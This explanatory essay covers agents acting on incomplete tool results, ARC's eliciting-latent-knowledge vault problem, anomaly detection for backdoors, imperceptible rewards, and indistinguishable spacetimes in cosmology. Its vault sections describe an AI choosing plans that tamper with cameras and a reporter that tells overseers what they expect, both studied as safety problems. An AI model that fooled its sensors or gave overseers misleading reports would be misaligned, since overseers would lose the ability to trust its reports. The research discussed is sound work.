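Suppose the search tool now adds the notice "more results" 5 per cent of the time when there are two reservations, and never when there is one.

The total-variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. We can calculate it by adding up the absolute differences for the individual outcomes and halving the total. After one search, the notice appears with probability 0 in one world and 0.05 in the other, so it doesn't appear with probability 1 and 0.95 respectively. The differences add up to 0.10, so the distance is 0.05. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, describes this distance as the limit on how well any test can distinguish two distributions from one sample.

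Zhao and colleagues prove that if the distance between the two worlds' transcripts is at most ε, the agent's probability of acting before asking differs by at most ε between the worlds. This follows because the distance, by definition, covers the event of acting before asking. An assistant that searches once and acts 95 per cent of the time with one reservation must therefore act at least 90 per cent of the time with two. An assistant that acts unless it sees the notice reaches the limit exactly, acting 100 per cent of the time with one reservation and 95 per cent with two.

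The distance depends on the policy. If the notice appears independently on each search, an assistant that searches ten times has a 40 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, and the distance rises to 0.40. Searching again wouldn't help if the tool always gave the same reply.

### Adding an instruction to check

An operator might try to fix this by telling the assistant to check that only one reservation matches. Zhao and colleagues' second proposition covers any such check that works from the transcript, including a line in the prompt or a program that reviews each cancellation. If two worlds are observationally equivalent, the check lowers the probability of acting before asking by the same amount in both. The proof applies the first proposition to the policy without the check and then to the policy with it.

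For example, if a warning lowers the rate of cancelling from 95 to 25 per cent when there are two reservations, it does the same when there is only one. The warning prevents some mistakes, but only by making the assistant ask just as many unnecessary questions.

If the worlds look similar but not identical, the two reductions can differ by at most the sum of two distances, one for the original policy and one for the policy with the check. In the example with the notice, if the check makes the assistant search ten times instead of once, its effects in the two worlds could differ by up to 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45. But if the permitted reads give the same results in both worlds, repeating them does not help. The assistant needs a new observation, either from a tool that shows more or from the user.

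### What the models did

Zhao and colleagues tested 36 earlier models, three of the newest Claude and GPT models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote 16 kinds of task, such as cancelling a reservation, and ran each one five times per condition, for 80 runs per condition. The agent could search, open a record by its identifier, and take an irreversible action. A run ended when the agent first sent a message without a tool call, so asking the user a question ended it.

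When two records matched, the search tool could return only the first, return the first with a note that more might exist, return one per page with the total number of matches, or list both. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model acted, for some of the models.

| Model | One match | Two, first only | Two, first with note | Two, one with count | Two, both listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
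| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100 | 100 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 sol | 96 | 93 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 astra | 98 | 96 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high effort) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100 | 100 | 100 | 18 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95 | 99 | 99 | 51 | 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 98 |

When the tool returned only the first match, the models acted about as often with two records as with one, as the first proposition predicts.

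The test worlds were not exactly equivalent. The four-digit identifiers differed between the one-record and two-record runs. An agent could also open a record the search had not returned by guessing its identifier, although ten random guesses would succeed only about one time in 1,000. With one match, the tool always showed the same reservation, but with two, either could come first. If each came first half the time, the total-variation distance would be at least 0.5, so the bound alone would allow a gap of 50 percentage points. The gaps were much smaller because a different flight or identifier gives an agent no reason to suspect a second reservation. Zhao and colleagues treat the gaps as descriptive because the worlds were not exactly equivalent.

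The note made the three newest Claude and GPT models much more cautious, but it didn't help them tell the two worlds apart because it said only that more records might exist. They made fewer mistakes but asked more unnecessary questions. When there was only one record, they acted in 4, 13 and 6 per cent of runs, almost the same as when there were two.

A line in the prompt had a similar effect. It told agents not to choose for the user if a description fitted more than one record. When the tool returned only the first match, this line lowered the rate at which agents acted on a single record by more than 20 points for 23 of the 36 earlier models. Each model's rate differed by no more than 9 points between cases with one matching record and cases with two.

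### When the tool reveals the second record

Showing an agent how many records match lets it tell the two worlds apart, but doesn't guarantee that it will behave differently in them. When given a count of two, the three newest Claude and GPT models opened the second record in every run and never acted. Many earlier models did not use the count. The 18 models that reliably acted on a single record still acted on two in an average of 65 per cent of runs with a count, and 24 per cent with both records listed. Llama 4 Maverick acted in all 80 runs with the count, although it correctly answered "two" every time it was asked how many records matched.

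The 36 earlier models acted in 8 per cent of the runs where they opened the second record and 74 per cent of those where they did not. More cautious models may also be more likely to open it, but within the same model and kind of task, the rate was still 48 percentage points lower on average when the model opened the record.

The prompt line also became more useful with a count. With both the line and the count, gpt-oss-120b acted in every run with one record and in none with two. Seven of the 36 earlier models used the line selectively in this way. The line made 16 others hold back in general, and they rarely acted even when the tool listed a single matching record.

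In another set of tasks, the user made a claim that the tool could contradict, such as "Delete the folder 'Q3 Drafts'. It is empty." A count of the folder's contents worked as well as a list. The 27 models that reliably acted when the claim was true acted on a false claim 28 per cent of the time on average when the tool counted the folder's one item, and 30 per cent when it listed the item. When the tool gave a count and the user made no claim, they acted 67 per cent of the time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier models check claims about the record they are about to change, but accept claims about other records without checking unless those records are in view.

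### Two customers with the same name

Zhao and colleagues also changed a customer-service benchmark called tau-bench, in which one language model plays a shop's customer and another, the agent, serves them. The benchmark's original lookup returns the first customer with a given name and zip code. The researchers added a second customer with the same name and zip code and ran 87 tasks with 13 earlier models. When the lookup returned the wrong customer, the agents changed that customer's account in about a quarter of conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11 of 40 conversations and GPT-6.1 sol in 7 of 40.

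In these tasks, the wrong account contained none of the orders the user was asking about, so an agent that read it had evidence of the mistake. In about a fifth of the conversations where an earlier model changed the wrong account, it had questioned the account first.

The next table compares four lookups for a user who knows their own street address. The first three rows average over which customer comes first in the database.

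| Lookup | Changed wrong account | Revealed other customer's data | Named other customer's street | Completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First match only | 12.9% | 46.0% | 14.2% | 38.4% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 11.1% | 54.9% |
| Every match, address partly hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| No match until the user's street fits | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

With only one customer of that name, the agents completed 66.0 per cent of tasks. Listing every match gave them the missing fact but also exposed the other customer's data. Partly hiding the addresses didn't stop the leak, because the agents read out the street names when asking the user to choose. The last lookup compares the user's street with the records on the server and withholds every candidate until one fits. It can't return the wrong account if the user truthfully gives their own street and only one account matches.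 But it doesn't prove who the user is, since anyone who knows the address could pass.

### Questions that separate the records

A question helps only if the answer can distinguish the two worlds. "Shall I cancel Sophia Silva's reservation?" would get a yes in both. If every answer has the same probability in both worlds, the proof of the first proposition still applies after the agent asks.

In the retail tasks, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 sol often asked for an email address, which the simulated customer didn't have. When every matching account was listed, the models never changed the wrong one, but they completed only 2 and 9 of 40 tasks, respectively. When the customer knew their street, the models completed 17 and 19.

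Models may also fail to ask for clarification. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that language models can recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely ask for clarification when answering it. Giving them retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous.

*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) reports a test in which agents that acted directly always chose the right tool but used it on the wrong person, document or other target in 24 to 26 per cent of runs. Checks that required a clear target removed these errors, but the agents completed fewer tasks directly because they stopped to ask. Whether the checks are worthwhile depends on how common and harmful the mistakes are. Zhao and colleagues' standard requires the agent to look or ask however unlikely a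 second record is, which is easier to justify for an irreversible cancellation than for a harmless search.

Lookups that return only one of several matches seem to be uncommon. Zhao and colleagues surveyed the code of 418 lookup tools and found only four clear cases, three of them in benchmarks. More often, tools cut longer lists short without warning. Among the tools outside benchmarks that limited their results, 40 per cent didn't indicate that more records existed. Most of these would still list both of Sophia Silva's reservations, because they returned at least ten records. Zhao and colleagues chose the tools by hand, so their survey can't show how often agents meet the problem in practice.

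Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to other software. Zhao and colleagues note that its 2025 version had no field for marking a tool's result as partial, and suggest adding one. Under the July 2026 specification (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026), a tool can reply that it needs more information from the user before it can finish. A booking tool could use this to check the user's street. The specification also labels finished calls "complete", but the label doesn't mean that the result includes every match.

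Even a clear sign that more results exist helps only if the agent follows it up. *Agents Don't Paginate* (Petrova, Mazniak and State, 2026) examined logs from one system that connects coding agents to other software. When the system cut off a long result, the agents never asked for the next part, but this pattern did not hold in two other sets of logs.

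## A vault watched only by cameras

The booking assistant's user could often supply the fact that the search tool left out. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a thought experiment in which the people in charge see too little. A diamond sits in a vault full of machinery that is too complicated for people to operate, so an AI operates it. The people can only watch the room through cameras.

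The AI uses a model that takes the camera images so far and a plan (a sequence of actions) and predicts the images the cameras would show if the AI carried out the plan. A search procedure runs many plans through the model and picks one whose predicted images people would rate highly. People can rate the images without understanding the plan.

Two plans can lead to the same images. Under the first, the AI keeps thieves out, and the diamond stays on its pedestal. Under the second, the diamond is gone, but a fake has replaced it or someone has tampered with the cameras. Suppose the first plan works 95 per cent of the time, and the cameras show an empty pedestal the rest of the time. The second always loses the diamond but shows the right images 99 per cent of the time. A search based only on the images will choose the second plan.

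Christiano and colleagues think installing many independent sensors is sensible, but they don't want to rely on them because a capable enough AI might find plans that fool those too. They would rather extract the information about the diamond that is already in the predictive model.

The model and the people get the same images and can read the same plan, but the model can make better use of the plan because the people can't follow it. Sensory equivalence compares two states under the same sequence of actions, and here the actions differ. To predict what the cameras will show after tampering, a good model has to determine what the plan does, so Christiano and colleagues expect its internal state to reflect the tampering.

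This advantage has limits. If the same plan could lead to either future by chance, with the same images, the model could give only a probability that the diamond was safe. And if a completed theft could never affect any later image, a model that kept only predictive states (see "Many mechanisms behind one interface") would not need to record it.

### Two ways of answering

To extract this information, Christiano and colleagues consider adding a "reporter", a second output that uses the model's internal computations to answer questions in words. They would train it on cases where people are confident of the answer, such as when a weaker AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope the reporter would then also answer correctly in harder cases.

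But training could produce either of two reporters. The "direct translator" answers from the predictor's internal state. For example, the predictor might represent what is at every point in space, while a person thinks in terms of "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag". The translator finds the point where the diamond is and converts it into the person's terms. The "human simulator" uses only the images and the plan, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

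| Case | Images show | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | diamond | yes | yes |
| Obvious theft | empty pedestal | no | no |
| Hidden theft | diamond | no | yes |

The training data can include only the first two kinds of case, because people would label the third wrongly. If the reporter trains on 10,000 correctly labelled cases, both methods get all of them right, so the data doesn't favour either. If people were fooled in 50 of those cases, the data would favour the human simulator, because a perfect one would still match all 10,000 labels while the direct translator would match only 9,950.

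*ELK prize results* describes one idea from the Alignment Research Center's contest for proposed solutions. It starts from a pair of worlds with identical observations, one where the diamond is safe and one where it has been stolen. A human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so we could reward reporters whose answers depend on what is actually happening. But a dishonest reporter could also earn this reward, for example by saying the diamond is safe in both worlds and changing its answer to some question nobody cares about.

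### Asking for the normal reason

In 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed an approach that doesn't depend on answers in words. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes it roughly as follows.

1. Collect cases where the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the model's own computations, of why it predicts images of a diamond in these cases.
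3. When a new plan also leads to predicted images of a diamond, check whether the same explanation still applies. If it doesn't, treat the plan as suspect.

The normal explanation for an unchanging image of the diamond might be that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. That explanation fails if a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, since the image then stays the same because someone copied the diamond's appearance. It would fail even for a perfect atom-for-atom copy. Normally the atoms stay in place because nothing disturbs them much, but here someone removed them all and put others in the same positions.

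ARC also suggests a small test case in the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that change by a fixed rule. A "glider" is a pattern that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. One sensor watches the cell at (25, 25) and another the cell at (75, 75), so a glider that sets off the first sets off the second 200 steps later. In all the training cases, a single glider causes both readings. In a new case, two gliders happen to reach the two sensors 200 steps apart, one at each. The readings are the same, so a detector would have to use the model's computations to distinguish the two causes.

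The main difficulty is finding the explanations. In 2022, ARC had no adequate definition of "explanation", and even with one, researchers would still need a way to find explanations for a very large network.

A detector might also be unable to tell two mechanisms apart. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with a test for prime numbers. If n is prime, aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n, for every whole number a. The number 561 also passes for every a, although it equals 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because its prime factors are all different and subtracting 1 from each gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. Someone who had only this test could not separate the two reasons for passing. Better tests exist, but the first test doesn't show how to find them. The post gives a guess of about 20 per cent for the chance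 that distinct mechanisms can always be told apart in a sense strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

A detector could also raise false alarms. Suppose a thief brings a tool that never appeared in the training cases, and the AI defeats the tool in a new way. The detector might flag this case even though the diamond is safe, because it is safe partly for a new reason. An ARC researcher listed false positives among the objections that seemed most serious, in a reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critical essay by a former ARC member.

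### The state of the work in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) made detecting unusual mechanisms a lower priority and turned to a more specific goal. *Competing with sampling* describes this goal as understanding a network's outputs better than one could by running it on random inputs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account from 2026, says that ARC has mostly set aside detecting unusual mechanisms for now, and that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

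Paul Christiano, who returned as ARC's executive director in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that the bottleneck will probably be finding explanations at all. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. According to another reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, ARC once expected to leave some facts about a network's computations unexplained, but now aims to explain all the computations and take only facts about the outside data as given. This at least makes the plan easier to test, because ARC can no longer excuse a failure by calling a computation inexplicable.

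Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many simpler detectors on language models trained to behave differently in certain contexts. Some did well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) had more success with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a network, in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. An image classifier might label a picture "aeroplane" because it shows wings, or because it contains a small checkerboard that the attacker chose as a trigger. To tell these cases apart, Keenan and colleagues make many small changes to the network's parameters and record how its error changes on the new picture and on a set of trusted ones. If the errors rise and fall together, the network is probably processing the pictures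 the same way. On language models, the method ranked a triggered input as more suspicious than a normal one at least 98 per cent of the time across several kinds of backdoor.

The evidence beyond backdoors is preliminary. Keenan and colleagues also assume, in explaining why the method works, that the unusual mechanism depends mostly on parameters that have little effect on normal behaviour. This is plausible for a backdoor, which has to stay hidden in ordinary use. But a model of the vault would use much of the same knowledge about light and cameras to predict both futures, so the two might be harder to separate.

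### Goals about what the sensors leave out

The vault's owners want the diamond, not pictures of it. Could an AI have that goal too, if its own readings were the same whether or not the diamond was there?

A Cartesian world model is a POMDP with no reward but with internal states for the agent. It is convenient for comparing possible goals, because a goal can assign value to world states, observations, the agent's internal states or its actions. In the vault example, an agent whose goal is to see images of a diamond gives the honest plan a value of 0.95 and the tampering plan 0.99. An agent with the same predictive model, but whose goal is for the diamond to be in the vault, gives them 0.95 and 0. So an agent's goal can depend on a difference the agent can't perceive, as long as its model includes that difference.

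But the model may be wrong, and readings can't always correct it, as with the agent that wanted to keep the five-state world out of state 2.

In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019), Vanessa Kosoy distinguishes rewards that an agent doesn't perceive from rewards that it could never find out about. If Alice in Dominica gives money to a malaria charity, she may never see the person it saves, but she could in principle go and check. If she cared about a being whose condition affected nothing observable, she would have no way to check.

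In the second case, learning can fail completely. Suppose an agent has two buttons, one of which always earns a reward, and it can never tell which from its readings. If it starts out thinking both equally likely, it can expect to earn the reward half the time. An agent that knew the right button would earn it every time, and this gap never closes. If we instead scored the agent by its own expected reward, which is one half for either button, it would appear to lose nothing, but only because we would no longer be comparing it with an agent that knows the right button.

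### An experiment in place of a reward signal

Kosoy's solution attaches rewards to "instrumental states", which are defined entirely by the probabilities of future readings under every policy. Sensorily equivalent states are therefore the same instrumental state and must have the same reward, as states 1, 4 and 5 must in the five-state world.

An even mixture of states 2 and 3 gives the same readings as state 4, so the reward for state 4 must be the average of the rewards for states 2 and 3. If state 2 has reward 1 and state 3 has reward 0, then states 1, 4 and 5 each have reward ½.

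This condition rules out some natural goals. In the box with two coins, the agent can lift only one cover before the box tosses both coins again, so it can't have the goal that the coins match. An even chance of two heads or two tails gives the same readings as an even chance of the two mixed results, whichever cover the agent lifts. The goal would value the first case at 1 and the second at 0, but no experiment could tell them apart. The agent can, however, have the goal of getting as many heads as possible. It can estimate the number of heads by lifting a cover at random and counting 2 for heads and 0 for tails, which gives the right number on average.

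Kosoy proves that this works in general. If a reward depends only on the instrumental state, respects mixtures and is continuous (so that readings in the far future matter very little), there is an experiment whose average score equals the reward. The experiment is a policy that is certain to stop, together with a rule for scoring what the agent saw. Conversely, every such experiment defines a reward of this kind. So the agent needs some way to test how well it is doing, but not a reward signal at every step.

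The test may itself do damage. In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent uses levers to make paperclips inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to look inside, but opening it sets off machinery that ruins whatever is there. The agent should open the shutter now and then to learn which levers work, and keep it closed the rest of the time so that the paperclips stay intact, even though it can't see them.

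Even an agent that can see everything around it may need a test. For example, a robot might have to sort gold and silver balls by weight without knowing which metal is heavier. It sees every ball, but has to weigh some to learn where they go. For cases like this, Kosoy proves a limit on how much an agent loses by having to learn, provided the test takes a bounded time on average and no mistake is irreversible. The agent alternates between acting on its current guess about the world and running the test.

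A guard might be able to enter the vault and examine the stone, and a reward could then depend on the result. But if the tampering would defeat every later check, the two futures would lead to the same instrumental state, and no reward of this kind could favour the real diamond. Kosoy also considers rewards that depend on both the instrumental state and the agent's history. These could penalise a tampering plan because the agent remembers carrying it out. But they are very permissive, because for any policy, someone could construct such a reward that makes the policy optimal.

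The agent's own destruction is a harder case. Suppose a bodyguard robot can save someone only by stepping in front of a bullet. If the robot receives the same blank reading forever afterwards, all futures after its destruction are one instrumental state with one reward, whether the person lives or dies. Kosoy considers treating the robot as a "ghost" that keeps receiving readings but can no longer act, and finds this fragile. Giving different rewards to the unobservable futures would solve the problem but remove any general guarantee that the robot can learn what to do. Kosoy prefers an external advisor who shows the robot when a sacrifice is right, and thinks a guarantee could be proved for this arrangement, but leaves the proof to later work.

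## Universes that no observer inside them can tell apart

Nobody can inspect a region of the universe whose light has not reached us. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, an observer could know everything that light and other signals can reveal and still not know which of several universes they live in.

### What can reach an observer

In general relativity, a universe is a spacetime. It consists of events, which are places at particular moments, and a metric that fixes the distances and durations between them. Nothing travels faster than light, so an observer can receive signals only from events whose light has had time to arrive. These events make up the observer's past light cone. In a drawing with time running upwards, they form a cone with the observer at the tip, because the region that could have sent the observer a signal is wider at earlier times.

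In *Observationally Indistinguishable Space-times* (1977), the philosopher David Malament works with the inside of the observer's past light cone, which he calls the observational past. It contains the events that could have sent the observer something travelling slower than light.

The observational past grows as the observer gets older, but it may never include everything. In one of Malament's examples, space is one-dimensional and shrinks, then expands faster and faster. If x is position and t is time, light moves at dx/dt = 1/cosh t. This speed falls so quickly on either side of t = 0 that a ray of light covers only π units of x in all of time. Even an observer who lived forever would see only a stretch of space 2π wide.

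Suppose that space in this universe is endless. We can make a second universe by cutting out a strip 2π wide and joining its sides, so that space becomes a circle. No observer in either universe can see far enough to find out which one they are in. The robots on the circle and the endless line had a similar problem, but a robot that dropped a pebble might have come back to it and learned that it was on the circle. That test fails here because neither a traveller nor a ray of light can get all the way round the circle.

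### Seen so far, or ever

Two regions of spacetime are isometric if we can match their events one to one, smoothly, so that all distances and durations agree. Clark Glymour, also in 1977, used this idea to define two spacetimes as observationally indistinguishable if, for every observer in either one who lives as long as possible, the other contains an observer with an isometric lifelong observational past. The endless and circular universes meet this definition.

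Malament added a weaker definition, which later authors have mostly used. A spacetime M is observationally indistinguishable from M′ if, for every event p in M, there is an event p′ in M′ whose observational past is isometric to that of p. The definition covers every event in M, so it applies wherever an observer might go. The relation need not be symmetric, because an observer in M gains nothing if someone in M′ can tell the two apart.

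The two definitions give different results for Minkowski spacetime, which is flat and has no gravity. An immortal observer there eventually sees everything, so the spacetime has no counterpart under Glymour's definition. Under Malament's, it is indistinguishable from its own earlier half, in which time stops at t = 0, because every event in either spacetime has the same kind of past. An observer in the full spacetime can therefore never rule out that time is about to end. Moore's experimenter was in a similar position, since the results of any finite experiment on a machine also fit some other machine that will behave differently later.

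### Malament's clothesline

Malament sketched a way to build a counterpart of the weaker kind for almost any spacetime M.

1. Choose a sequence of events p₁, p₂, … whose observational pasts together cover all of M. Every spacetime has such a sequence.
2. Copy each of these pasts separately and hang the copies in a row, like washing on a line.
3. Fill the gaps with any spacetime that joins the copies smoothly.

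Every event in M is in the past of some pᵢ. Anything that can send a signal to that event can also send one to pᵢ, so the same copy contains the event's whole observational past. The line therefore contains whatever an observer in M has seen. We can choose the filler freely, so we can make the new spacetime different from M.

Like a sensor-preserving modification (see "Changing the world without changing what the sensors report"), this leaves what observers receive as it was. But the filler might break the laws of physics. Manchak (2009), in *Can we know the global structure of spacetime?*, solved this problem by using more copies of M as the filler, and turned Malament's conjecture into a theorem:

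*Let M be any spacetime that is not causally bizarre and that satisfies any set of local conditions. Then there is a spacetime M′, not isometric to M, that satisfies the same local conditions and from which M is observationally indistinguishable.*

A spacetime is causally bizarre if the observational past of some event is the whole spacetime, including that event's future. Such a spacetime always contains closed timelike curves, along which a traveller could return to their own past. Two spacetimes are locally isometric if every event in either one has a neighbourhood isometric to some region of the other. A condition, such as Einstein's equation, is local if any two locally isometric spacetimes either both satisfy it or both fail it. Manchak also assumes that spacetimes are smooth, connected and four-dimensional, with a consistent direction of time.

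The proof uses an endless row of complete copies of M, labelled A₁, B₁, A₂, B₂ and so on. Each Aᵢ has to preserve the past of pᵢ. Since M is not causally bizarre, some event s lies outside that past. Everything in the future of s lies outside it too, because otherwise s could reach pᵢ through those later events. This leaves room in Aᵢ for a slit, a piece of space at one moment, that doesn't touch the past of pᵢ.

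Manchak cuts the same slit in Aᵢ and Bᵢ and joins the two slits crosswise, so that whatever enters the slit in one copy comes out in the other. A second slit links Bᵢ to Aᵢ₊₁ in the same way. If the copies also contain the same matter, a traveller who goes through the slit from A₁ arrives in B₁ just as an identical double arrives in A₁. Every event in the chain has a small region around it that is a copy of a region of M, so the local conditions still hold.

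The edges of the slits don't fit together, and Manchak leaves them out. *Observations and predictions from past lightcones* (2021) points out that M′ therefore has infinitely many holes.

Looking at stars or radiation doesn't help the observer either. Malament extends the definitions to matter, and the clothesline construction can copy the matter along with the geometry.

### What differs between the twins

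In 2011 Manchak strengthened the theorem by removing one more event from B₁. The resulting twin lacks four global properties, even if M has all of them.

| Global property | Rough meaning |
|---|---|
| Global hyperbolicity | The state of all of space at one moment determines the rest of history |
| Inextendibility | The spacetime is not part of a larger one |
| Freedom from holes | No events are missing |
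| Spatial isotropy | At every event, all directions in space are alike |

Some global properties are easier to refute than to confirm. Malament shows that if a universe contains a closed causal loop, some observers have the whole loop in their past and can know about it. If it contains none, no observer can ever be sure of that, because there might be one outside the region they can observe. Similarly, an observer may be able to discover that a universe is not globally hyperbolic, but can never establish that it is.

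Linford (2026), in *Observational Indistinguishability and the Beginning of the Universe*, asks whether we could know that the universe had a beginning. Linford argues that a beginning requires at least that every path into the past ends after a finite length and that a single order of time covers all events. Manchak proved in 2016 that any spacetime has an indistinguishable twin without such an order. Linford proves that if every path into the past ends, and the spacetime is not causally bizarre, it has an indistinguishable twin in which some paths go back forever.

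The general proof attaches flat, empty spacetime to B₁, and the result may break a local law that holds in M. Linford therefore builds a more realistic twin for expanding universes filled with dust (matter without pressure). It replaces B₁ with a ball of dust that bursts into empty space from a white hole, the time-reverse of a black hole. The twin satisfies Einstein's equation and has no negative energy, but some paths through the empty space have no beginning. So even if astronomers could trace everything they see back to a Big Bang, they couldn't conclude that all of spacetime began there.

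### Does this support Quine?

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine held that even all possible evidence might not determine which theory is true. According to *On Empirical Equivalence and Duality* (2020), Quine's *On empirically equivalent systems of the world* (1975) identifies a theory's empirical content with the observation conditionals it implies. Observation conditionals are statements that certain observations will follow if certain others have occurred. Two theories are empirically equivalent if they imply the same observation conditionals.

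Manchak's twins don't quite illustrate Quine's idea. Butterfield (2014) notes in *On Under-determination in Cosmology* that philosophers usually count all possible observations, made anywhere by anyone, while cosmologists ask what one observer could collect. The pooled observations of everyone in M′ would reveal the missing edges of the slits, and nobody in M would report anything similar. Glymour's pairs come closer, because every lifelong record in one universe also occurs in the other.

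The twins are also solutions of the same theory, so only the history of the universe remains undetermined, not its laws. This makes the result narrower than Quine's claim but harder to dismiss. Quine allowed that we can protect a belief from contrary evidence by changing enough of our other beliefs. The theorem requires no such changes because it assumes general relativity.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes two objections that Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin made in 1991 to arguments like Quine's. The first is that empirical equivalence may not last. Two theories that agree on all observations today may disagree later, because new instruments change what we can observe and scientists change the background assumptions they use to derive predictions.

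Better instruments can't tell two such universes apart, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows everything in the observational past. That includes the universe's first 400,000 years or so, when it was opaque to light, which gravitational waves might one day let us observe. But a better background theory might allow only one of the two universes, which would end the equivalence in the way Laudan and Leplin predicted. Butterfield notes that we have every reason to expect the current theory, general relativity, to fail in black holes and in the very early universe.

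Laudan and Leplin's second objection is that two theories with the same observable consequences can have unequal support. For example, one may follow from a more general theory that has other evidence in its favour. Here, both twins are solutions of the same general theory, and any evidence for a local law supports them equally. In 1993 the philosopher John Earman used indistinguishable cosmological models to argue that Laudan and Leplin had dismissed the problem too easily. But the theorem doesn't rule out that a principle about the universe as a whole could favour one twin, if we had reason to believe that principle.

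### Norton's missing warrant

Norton (2009), in *Observationally Indistinguishable Spacetimes*, points out that the theorem shows only that we can't tell the twins apart by deduction or by inductions about local conditions. We don't normally ask for deductive proof. For example, we are confident that electric charge will be conserved tomorrow, though past observations don't entail it.

It seems we can choose between the twins by similar reasoning. An observer in Minkowski spacetime has always found each millisecond followed by another, and so expects time not to stop at t = 0. Nobody has ever seen a passage to a duplicate universe, so we expect not to see one. If space could be either a circle or a circle two or three times as long that repeats the same contents, we prefer the shorter circle.

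Norton finds these inferences irresistible but can't say what justifies them. One candidate is the rule that what has always happened will go on happening. But an observer in a universe that will end in a big crunch has also seen every millisecond followed by another, and time there will still end. If we allow exceptions to the rule, we need some way to know whether this case is one of them.

Simplicity is another possible reason to prefer one of these universes, but Norton sees it as a fallible rule of thumb, with no clear standard for what counts as simple. It can also conflict with other principles, such as the assumption that spacetime extends as far as it can. Physicists who make this assumption have asked why spacetime would stop when it could continue, and the same reasoning would favour the universe with more duplicates.

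Norton's theory is that facts about the subject, not general rules, justify inductive inferences. According to quantum theory, a radioactive atom has a 50 per cent chance of decaying within one half-life and a 99.9 per cent chance within ten, and these facts justify near certainty that it will decay within ten half-lives. General relativity allows many ways to continue the spacetime we have observed, but gives no probabilities for them. Norton concludes that induction may apply less widely than we thought.

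### Ruling out the constructed universes

Fano and Cinti (2021), in *Careful with Those Scissors, Eugene! Against the Observational Indistinguishability of Spacetimes*, argue that we need not take Manchak's twins seriously, because these spacetimes have features that no physical process produced. They say a spacetime can match a reasonable one in every small region without being reasonable itself, and they propose an extra condition that the twins fail. *Observations and predictions from past lightcones* looks for conditions under which indistinguishable spacetimes would have to be isometric.

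This is a good objection to the slits, since nothing that happens in M′ would cut them. It also applies to Linford's dust universe, which satisfies Einstein's equation but is still joined to the other copies through slits. Linford agrees that the clothesline is implausible, but replies that it is only one way to prove that a twin exists. Even if each twin is improbable, it may not be improbable that one of them is real. That chance is hard to assess, though, for the reason Norton gives. Linford also cites Gordon Belot (2023), who used variants of the definition to construct much less monstrous counterparts for standard models of the universe.

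Banning unphysical constructions, such as slits or missing events, might remove the guarantee that almost every spacetime has a twin. It would still allow the endless and circular universes, which have neither slits nor missing events.

### Preferring the simpler universe

The other answer is to prefer the simpler universe, as some philosophers do in reply to scepticism (see "The brain in a vat"). Cosmologists' specific version of this is the cosmological principle, which holds that on large scales space is the same everywhere and in all directions. Butterfield explains that this simplifies the choice, because the metric then depends only on whether space is flat, positively curved or negatively curved, and on how its scale changes over time.

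The principle fits what we can see. Galaxies gather in clusters and superclusters, but there seems to be no structure larger than about 300 million light years. The observable universe contains thousands of regions of that size, and many kinds of evidence suggest that they are alike on average.

All this evidence comes from inside our past light cone. To apply the principle to the whole universe, we have to assume that the rest is similar, the step Norton could not justify. Spatial isotropy is also one of the four properties that Manchak's stronger twin lacks. Linford adds that many cosmologists think a brief, very rapid expansion called inflation smoothed out the region we see. If so, we should expect that region to look uniform even if the universe beyond it is not.

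Simplicity doesn't clearly decide between the endless and circular universes either. The circle contains less, but the endless line has a simpler shape, and both are uniform. Similarly, flat three-dimensional space could be endless, or it could be a cube whose opposite faces join, so that anything leaving through one face comes back through the other. If the cube were small enough, astronomers might see the same region in two directions. But Copi and colleagues (2026), in a review Linford cites, note that if inflation lasted too long, any effects of such a shape would be too far away for us to see.

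## The brain in a vat

The brain in a vat is philosophy's best-known case of sensory equivalence. A brain floats in a vat of nutrients, wired to a computer that simulates a world. The computer sends the brain the signals its senses would receive in that world and uses the brain's outgoing signals to move a simulated body, so when the brain decides to turn its head, the view turns. The case puts in doubt whether the things we see are there, whereas observers who can't tell two universes apart can at least trust that the stars they see are there.

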